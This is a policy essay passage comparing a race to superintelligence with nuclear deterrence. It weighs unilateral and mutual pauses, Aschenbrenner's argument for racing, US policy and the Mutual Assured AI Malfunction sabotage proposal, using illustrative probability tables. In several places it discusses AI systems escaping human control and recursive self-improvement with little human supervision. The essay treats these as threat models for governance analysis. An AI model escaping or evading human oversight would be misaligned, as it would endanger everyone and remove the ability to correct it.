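A two-sided nuclear war is nearly impossible once one superpower has disarmed, but a single developer can lose control of superintelligence even if its rivals have stopped building it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that when one developer drops out of the race, those still in it pose the same risk it wanted to avoid. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

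McMahan's argument is much weaker when applied to a unilateral pause. His fourth premise was that disarming would lower the chance of war by at least about as much as it raised the chance of domination. A state that pauses alone raises the chance of domination but may hardly lower the chance of extinction, and may even raise it if its rival is more careless.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a leading country and a follower six months behind, using illustrative figures rather than estimates. When the leader capped its own monthly risk, it became less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the overall chance of one rose. The cap slowed the leader most when its AI was already very capable, which gave the follower time to catch up at a dangerous stage.

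The model is also somewhat reassuring for a state that pauses. The follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress by picking up ideas from the leader, so when the leader stops, the follower slows down too and takes twelve months to close a six-month gap. Nuclear disarmament differs in this respect, because the United States giving up its missiles would not have reduced the number the Soviet Union already had.

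None of this is yet an argument for racing, because a second racer lowers the risk of extinction only if it would build more safely than its rival, or if winning would let it stop the rival from building at all. Otherwise it adds another project that could go wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They doubt any state could be certain of this, and they think a rival is less likely to race against a state that holds back.

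A state that pauses can also keep working on safety and share the results. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when its rival loses control of a weapon, or of a superintelligence. The fact that one builder is enough is therefore a strong argument against a unilateral pause, but it supports a mutual pause at least as much as it supports racing.

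### Winning means building it

A nuclear deterrent succeeds if nobody ever fires it, but a race to superintelligence succeeds only when someone builds superintelligence, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their field, argued in TIME in 2023 that one side can at least come out ahead in an ordinary arms race, while the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

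She compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. In a later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city has poor reason to pull one in just because other cities are doing it.

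A reader correctly replied that soldiers from a rival's horse would not stop at the rival's walls, since an AI that escaped control anywhere would threaten everyone. The image shows why winning might be worthless, but it doesn't show that a city would be safe if it left its own horse outside. That city would also have to persuade the others to do the same.

The difference therefore favours pausing over racing, at least for anyone who thinks control is likely to fail, but it may not restrain governments. *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, argues that a huge advantage for whoever comes first replaces the nuclear stalemate with a race, in which each side may launch an unsafe system to stop the other from launching one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) even derives conditions under which the size of a shared catastrophe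 has no effect on the decision.

Sabotage deterrence is closer to nuclear deterrence here, because it works best when nobody has to carry out the threat. It may even have an advantage. Kavka had to defend intending a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out, since the attack it was meant to deter would already have happened. A state that disables a dangerous AI project at least removes the danger, provided the sabotage doesn't start a war.

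### One dangerous step or a risk every year

Nuclear deterrence has to work every year for as long as the weapons exist. A hypothetical 1 per cent annual chance of war would add up to about a 26 per cent chance over thirty years and 63 per cent over a century. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that deterrence will fail in the long run.

Some of the risk from AI might instead come all at once. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the distinction between state risk and step risk to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, such as living with nuclear weapons. Step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls transition risk, comes from moving from one situation to another. Gan uses both, with state hazard accumulating for each month that a capable model is in use and step hazard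 coming with each increase in capability.

If most of the danger lies in the step, Lackey's doubt that deterrence could last 10,000 years is not an argument against racing, because a country that got through the transition safely would not have to repeat it. But a danger that comes only once is also worth preparing for. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Belief in a single dangerous step can therefore support either racing through it or waiting until people are better prepared. The choice depends on how fast safety research progresses and how long a pause could last.

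A pause has its own yearly risk. Existing AI can still do harm, although both Gan and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assume this hazard falls as safety research continues. The agreement could also collapse. Countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the frontier sooner, and the other side would have less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower needs twelve months to catch up at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. The monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive as that time shrinks, and after about nineteen months it costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last nearly thirty-two months.

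Sabotage deterrence has a similar limit, since Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff they describe to last for decades. Like nuclear deterrence, these policies must keep working year after year, but only until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the danger would end with the transition. Even if the first human-level AI were safe, a more powerful successor might not be. Governments might also prevent misuse for years and then fail once. In either case, a state that won the race would still face a recurring risk, and racing would lose its one advantage over nuclear deterrence.

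### The benefits column

Nobody expected nuclear weapons to bring medical advances. Nuclear technology did provide a new source of energy, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, but a country could keep its power stations and give up its bombs. Separating the benefits of superintelligence from its dangers would be much harder, because the same system that might end disease might also escape control.

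Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this changes the decision completely. About 170,000 people die every day, so forgoing superintelligence is not a safe alternative. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient, but without it the disease eventually will.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that with superintelligence they would have 1,400, because medicine could keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit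 would be 33 per cent.

These limits are so high partly because Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In his case against deterrence, McMahan gave great weight to future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but very little from a delay of a few decades. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work, but notes his 2003 argument that even very long delays could be worthwhile from an impersonal point of view if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's new paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

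The benefits Bostrom describes count against a permanent ban and against long delays, but they do not require anyone to beat a rival. A patient gains just as much from a cure that another country's AI discovers, if that country shares it. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Carlsmith accepts that delay would deprive people of these benefits, but still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold AI development back considerably.

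### Companies, and what inspectors can count

Governments owned the nuclear arsenals, but most of the leading AI systems are built by private companies, whose interests can differ from everyone else's. Grace observed in TIME that it may not matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it could matter a great deal to the companies' researchers and investors. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. This is a reason to be careful with claims that a rival is about to win, though they could still be true.

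Companies are also easier to restrain than rival states, because they have a government above them. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation. He would bar companies from proceeding with dangerous AI development unless a neutral third party certified that they met clear safety standards, and he would expect their evidence to be at least as detailed as what regulators now ask for in nuclear power or commercial aviation. The presence of companies therefore gives some support to pausing at home, but it does much less to settle what a country should do about foreign competitors.

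Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Two states could disagree about which is ahead, and might even go to war with both expecting to win. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary pause would fail because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Their own proposal, sabotaging dangerous projects, has a related difficulty because a state must first find them.

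Counting chips is easier than measuring what an AI system can do. Gan describes Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would declare their computing power and let inspectors count chips and audit data centres. That could work as long as the most advanced AI needs large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually remove that need, which would make both inspection and sabotage less effective.

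Poor measurement thus makes both kinds of mutual restraint harder, but it doesn't make racing safer, because a state that cannot measure its lead does not know how much it can slow down for safety work without falling behind.

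## The case for racing to stay ahead of a rival

The best argument for racing is that superintelligence is dangerous but someone will build it regardless, that the first to do so may be able to dominate everyone else, and that only a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and be careful without being overtaken.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, gave the first full statement of this case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The essays reportedly became influential in US policy circles.

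Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. Such a lead might even be decisive against a nuclear power, for example if millions of mouse-sized drones could find and sabotage its weapons.

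He argues that China could compete. By 2024 it could make AI chips that were only two or three times worse for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. In the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected American companies to have better algorithms, but thought their security was so poor that China could steal them. He has less evidence about whether China would try. He recommends planning for a "full-throated" Chinese effort because he expects that, as AI improves, the Communist Party will see how much falling behind would hurt it.

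Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and thinks developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of it to make sure they can control what they are building. A country two years ahead could do that without losing its lead, but one only two months ahead would "almost certainly race, no holds barred". Even if it won, the struggle might have brought the world close to destruction.

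He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", at least early on. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by secretly building more. In AI, a side that cheated might gain a permanent advantage within months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give another argument for it. Safety researchers may need very capable AI, both to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development could slow safety research too.

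### The case in Washington

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and calls winning it "imperative". It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could achieve much of this with chips, software and exports, without being first to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call such competition a race unless it had a finish line in the form of a decisive advantage.

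Think tanks have used this argument against proposed bans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) replied that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, 2026). AEI pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

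An earlier reply, AEI's *Stop the AI Pause*, cites the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them. That treaty had no inspections, so the example is a good reason to distrust other agreements that lack them. It is weaker evidence against an agreement that includes inspections. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), a response to a ban proposed in Congress, argues that China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does, so a ban would give up the lead without removing the danger.

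President Trump made the same case in September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump accepted some regulation but wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help address the risks.

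In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as a member. Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). He may mean only that Chinese domination is more likely than loss of control, not that it would be worse.

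### Winning, deterring and bargaining

People who favour racing have at least three aims. Some want to win, which means gaining a decisive advantage for their own country. Trump's slogan suggests this aim. Racing to win makes sense only if all three disasters are unlikely: the United States losing control of its AI, China finishing first, and China attacking before the United States finishes.

Others want to deter China, which only requires stopping it from gaining a decisive advantage, so a tie would be good enough. AEI's remark that good actors with AI will be needed to block bad ones fits this aim. Of the aims behind racing, this is the most similar to keeping a nuclear arsenal. But in a tie, two countries would be building superintelligence, and both would have to keep control of it.

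A third group wants to bargain from strength. Aschenbrenner also belongs here, because he would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Beall (2025) said in written testimony to a congressional committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Like Aschenbrenner, he wanted the United States to out-compete China, but he was open to narrow talks on superintelligence and perhaps a deal if both sides could verify it.

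| Aim of racing | What has to be unlikely | What its defenders argue for | What they mostly assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Losing control; China finishing first; China attacking before the finish | China can compete, but the United States can stay ahead | A lead will buy enough safety; China will not attack |
| Deter | China getting far ahead; either side losing control; war between near-equals | A country that stops will fall behind | Near-equals will not fight; both will build carefully |
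| Bargain from strength | Losing control or war before the deal; cheating after it | A treaty between equals would be unstable | The losing side will accept the deal and trust the winner |

Aschenbrenner puts no figure on any of these risks. His evidence about chips and electricity helps in assessing one of them, the chance that China catches up. He also sees a "real chance" that all this will happen during a world war and expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. He does not compare the danger of war with the danger of domination.

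The aims can also conflict. Nobody has to win if a near-tie is stable, but a near-tie will not deter anyone for long if a lead of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks plausible.

Bargaining from strength could also provoke a preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state has more reason to start one if its rival cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate it. Aschenbrenner's plan would require China to accept such a promise from the United States, which would soon be strong enough to break it. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume both that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking and that the Americans could then intimidate China or overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

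Aschenbrenner answers that China would know it could not win and would have no better option. He cites the precedent of the United States offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for promises not to build weapons. That worked fairly well with countries that had no bomb, but the Soviet Union rejected American terms for international control while the United States still had a monopoly, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Beall's version is more promising here because talks could begin while both sides still had something to trade.

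### Does the winner gain a decisive advantage?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. There may be no level at which AI lets its owner dominate everyone one level below, though racers tend to assume there is. AI at level 30 might be able to overpower AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29. In that case, a country would need a large lead to dominate its rivals.

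They give several reasons why getting far ahead would be difficult. More computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so it may be easier to catch up than to pull away, especially for a follower that can train its models on the leader's outputs. A follower can also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means keeping out the best-resourced state attackers. And a rival about to lose might sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

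Converting better AI into military power could take a long time too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that AI was rather unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture.

Aschenbrenner would reply that an intelligence explosion changes all this. A few months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it, and the first superintelligence might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had built any robot factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the faster AI improves itself, the more likely people are to lose control of it, and nobody gains a decisive advantage from AI they don't control. This means that racers who count on an intelligence explosion to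 make victory decisive must also accept a greater risk of losing control, although a winner who kept control could still have a decisive advantage.

The Gulf War comparison also holds only if the lead is long. If superintelligence brings a century of military progress in ten years, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about what the coalition had over Iraq, while a three-month lead equals two and a half years. Aschenbrenner thinks progress might be even faster at the critical moment, and he may be right, but the Gulf War isn't evidence for that.

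These doubts weaken the case for racing to win and make losing less frightening. If China finished a few months ahead but gained no decisive advantage, the United States could still defend itself and catch up. A short unilateral pause would then be much safer than supporters of racing fear. A long pause might not be, because China could use the time to go from level 15 to level 30. Deterring China is therefore the reason for racing that these doubts weaken least, but it only requires the United States to stay reasonably close.

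Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that security at American AI companies is poor. He wants the government to impose strict security at their laboratories within a year or two. Until the laboratories are secure, faster American development may also speed up China's, because China could steal the work.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, found little evidence in China's public rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources that it was racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in a real race, one would not expect researchers to move freely between countries, or expect companies to publish so many of their models. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the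 competition with China is not a race and would not be worth running if it were.

Spending supports the same conclusion. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But it also says that American export controls leave Chinese companies short of computing power, so their low spending may partly reflect what they can buy rather than what they want. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, do talk about building human-level general AI.

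Supporters of racing have several replies. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* asserts that Chinese developers have nearly caught up, with substantial help from the Communist Party and often by suspicious means. Aschenbrenner could say he never claimed China was racing in 2024, only that it would start once it understood the stakes. And public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, though the large data centres that the most advanced AI now needs would be hard to hide.

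ITIF's claim is harder to answer because it does not depend on China racing. A country that develops AI at an ordinary pace will overtake one that has stopped, if the stop lasts long enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is about whether China is racing to build superintelligence, and is of little use for predicting whether it would slow down if the United States did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a rival would be less likely to race in that case, which is plausible but untested.

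American policy is not consistent either. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on AI chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the US government has not always acted as if it were in a race. If US policy can differ this much from the government's constant talk of winning, China's statements and policies may also be poor guides to its intentions.

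### How much lead is there to spend?

Aschenbrenner's plan for safety depends on a lead of about two years, and it is far from clear that the United States has one. Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that America was "leading substantially" over China, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In May, however, the Washington Examiner had described China as having nearly caught up. Neither gave the lead in months, but one can still work out how much a pause would reduce leads of different lengths.

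If the United States pauses AI development for six months to work on safety while China continues at its previous pace, a two-year lead shrinks to 18 months, a seven-month lead shrinks to one month, and a three-month lead becomes a three-month deficit. If a country must finish at least six months ahead to win decisively, a seven-month lead allows a pause of only one month.

A pause may use up less of the lead than this, because the follower in Gan's model slowed down when the leader stopped and took twice the length of the gap to catch up. If that held for a three-month gap, the United States could stop for about six months before China caught up.

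A short lead also weakens the argument that racing helps safety research by giving it more capable AI to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if the lead is too short for anyone to stop when a test finds danger.

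Export controls can lengthen the lead without faster development at home. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told the Senate that they were important for preserving America's advantages. When the Trump administration loosened them, the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that controls can also damage other American interests, such as dominance of the global market, and that badly designed ones have often backfired. Whether controls are worthwhile depends a good deal on how soon one expects superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is near enough to race for should therefore want them to be tight. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, lists their loosening among the ways events have diverged from Aschenbrenner's expectations. Even tight controls on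 chips would not prevent the theft of a finished model.

A longer lead makes AI safer only if the government is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner for assuming that it would be, and say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. When a reporter asked Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he gave America's lead over China as a reason to keep going.

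## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

A state that doubts it can win a race, or doubts that its rival would be careful after winning, can instead try to stop anyone from finishing. This is the aim of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the system of mutual sabotage threats that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing.

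### Two reasons to stop a rival

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans keep control of it, they may be able to dominate China. If they lose control, it could destroy China along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China's survival is in danger either way, so its leaders have a reason to stop the American project even if they don't know which outcome is more likely. If China were ahead, American leaders would have the same reason.

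People who want to race and people who want to pause disagree about whether extinction or domination by a rival is the greater danger, but both should want to stop a rival's project. The case for sabotage therefore doesn't depend on how much worse extinction would be than domination, though it does require comparing both with the war that sabotage might start.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who answered MAIM's critics in September 2025, expect even a country's allies to worry about its AI project, since a loss of control would threaten them too. They think both dangers would be greatest during an intelligence recursion, because it could set off an intelligence explosion. In a recursion, AI systems do all the work of designing their successors, with very little human supervision.

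Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states could disrupt such a project fairly easily. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but the time and effort required would make it fall behind its competitors.

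### From spying to open attack

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects and might then covertly interfere with the training of an AI system. The next steps are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough, as David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025).

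Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and learn to tell these from harmless ones, such as data centres that only run consumer AI services. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. In time they would let each other carry out inspections, so that no government had to rely on spies alone.

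They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so well that a rival feared losing its ability to stop them. A state that accepts MAIM therefore deliberately leaves some of its most valuable technology open to attack, much as each superpower's cities stayed open to the other's missiles.

### A description or a proposal?

Hendrycks and colleagues both describe MAIM and recommend it. They argue that it is already the default, because states have the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and then explain how to maintain it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published in April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim was the main one, and a commenter defending the proposal agreed that it could have been clearer. Hendrycks and Khoja's later version is easier to follow. They predict that states will feel an impulse to sabotage,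 and recommend measures to turn that impulse into stable deterrence.

Abecassis asked why, if sabotage is the default, nobody had seen states threaten or attack each other's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. A defender could answer that in 2025 no project was close enough to superintelligence to frighten a government into doing so, or that any sabotage was secret.

There have since been some signs of alarm. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This shows that a senior official considers American AI dangerous, but a government can fear cyberattacks on its power grid without expecting to be dominated by the United States.

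Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put numbers on the prediction in December 2025. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and breaks the argument into three steps:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
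- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one person's judgements, and raising each by 10 points would bring the product to 39 per cent, while lowering each by 10 would bring it to 15. Delaney also notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard, so a lower third figure probably implies a lower second one.

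### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM relies on the threat of prevention rather than retaliation, so its closest nuclear precedents are also preventive, such as Bertrand Russell's call for preventive war against the Soviet Union.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is close to AI dominance |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
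| If the state waits to be sure | It can still retaliate | It may be too late |
| If the state acts on a false alarm | It starts a nuclear war | It attacks a harmless project and may start a war |

The third row matters most for stability. A state whose missile submarines can survive an attack does not have to trust its early-warning system, because it can wait to see whether a warning is real and still retaliate if it is. But a state that waits for proof that its rival is about to build superintelligence may not get that proof until the rival has already built it, so it has to act on uncertain evidence or not act at all.

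Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. An attack crosses a clear line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive the attack and would almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and that the other three features are doubtful.

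Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard, because sabotage requires neither weapons that can survive an attack nor attribution. A government that expects its project to be wrecked has a reason not to start it, even if it doesn't know who would wreck it. Both points are fair, but Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early, limited sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. For that to work, the rival has to know who did it and why. Otherwise, it may take the sabotage for an accident or blame the wrong country.

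Michael Mazarr raises a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation. He says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side knowing it could not get away with striking first. Under MAIM, striking first is the accepted response to a threat.

### Four more unknown probabilities

Estimating MAIM's risks requires four probabilities that nobody can measure: that a state detects a dangerous project in time, that it mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one, that its sabotage works, and that an attack escalates to war. Suppose a rival has one dangerous project and five harmless ones that look similar from outside. The state makes one attack on each project it believes is dangerous, and the attacks are independent. The figures below are invented.

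| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| State detects the dangerous project in time | 70% | 90% |
| State mistakes a given harmless project for a dangerous one | 10% | 2% |
| Sabotage works | 60% | 90% |
| An attack escalates to war | 10% | 2% |
| **State stops the dangerous project** | **42%** | **81%** |
| **War** | **about 12%** | **about 2%** |

In the pessimistic column, the state has a 70 per cent chance of detecting the dangerous project and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance of sabotaging it successfully, so the chance of stopping it is 42 per cent. If the state attacks the project, the chance of war is 10 per cent, which makes the overall chance of war over that project 7 per cent. Each of the five harmless projects adds another 1 per cent, or about 5 per cent in total.

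Suppose that the dangerous project, left alone, has a 20 per cent chance of ending in extinction or domination. On the pessimistic figures, the policy of sabotage reduces that chance by about 8 percentage points but raises the chance of war by about 12. The policy is then worthwhile only if the disasters it prevents are on average at least about 1.4 times as bad as the war. On the optimistic figures, it reduces the chance of disaster by 16 points and raises the chance of war by 2. None of the figures in either column is absurd, but the two sets lead to very different verdicts on the policy.

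This calculation applies only when the rival tests the threat. MAIM's defenders hope the threat will stop most dangerous projects from starting. Even if it stopped all of them, states could still misread harmless projects as dangerous, and harmless projects account for 5 of the 12 points in the pessimistic column.

A state can improve the first two probabilities together only by getting better information. If it just becomes more suspicious and attacks on weaker evidence, it will catch more dangerous projects but also hit more harmless ones.

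### Seeing the danger in time

A red line is an activity that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human help. They think disruption is clearly warranted in that case. Abecassis finds this line much too close to the danger. Some people think a recursion could run too fast for a rival to notice and respond, and even one that took months would leave little room for mistakes.

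The line is also hard to see, and foreign spies would have to judge from a distance how close a country is to it. AI takes over research gradually, so a country can approach a full recursion in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI also tends to improve at many things together, so a company that wants a better programming assistant will probably end up with a better AI researcher too. Abecassis adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next system will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow considerably after its main training.

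Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because the company had built it with much less computing power than they expected. The United States might also overestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when China was really preparing a national cloud computing service.

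Arnold also worries about secrecy. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it. Its rival knows this and will trust reassuring evidence less. Each side might then expect the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty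 of time to disrupt it.

A vague threat can make a rival cautious, but it doesn't help the state making it decide when to act. An official in Beijing would still have to judge whether a particular American data centre is running recursive AI self-improvement or serving customers.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that the plan for getting them is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat works only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line that triggers sabotage, and it needs inspections to tell. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary spying and rough lines and improve both over time. While security at AI companies remains poor, spies can probably see enough for a state to start this way.

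But keeping security poor for that purpose makes theft easier, because a spy who can watch a project can often steal from it. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article regarded stealing a finished model as arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft does make domination less likely, but it also leaves two countries with a dangerous AI system instead of one, and either could lose control of it.

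Abecassis would solve the problem by drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, both of which are easier to monitor. A line that early would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and MAIM would become a way to enforce a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to halt dangerous development.

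### Would the threat stop anyone?

Deterrence by punishment threatens to make a rival worse off even if it succeeds, as economic sanctions might, while deterrence by denial convinces it that it will fail. MAIM relies mainly on denial. In their RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr saw this as a weakness, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or continues until someone sabotages it, so it may as well continue.

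Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to the first state to build it, and a failed attempt loses 5. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, the attempt has an expected value of 16 (20 per cent of 100, minus 80 per cent of 5). Sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to make the expected value negative. If the rival also threatened reprisals elsewhere that did 30 units of damage, the expected value would fall to minus 14 and the state should give up. But reprisals are much more likely to lead to war, which is why Abecassis regards a shift from denial to punishment as dangerous.

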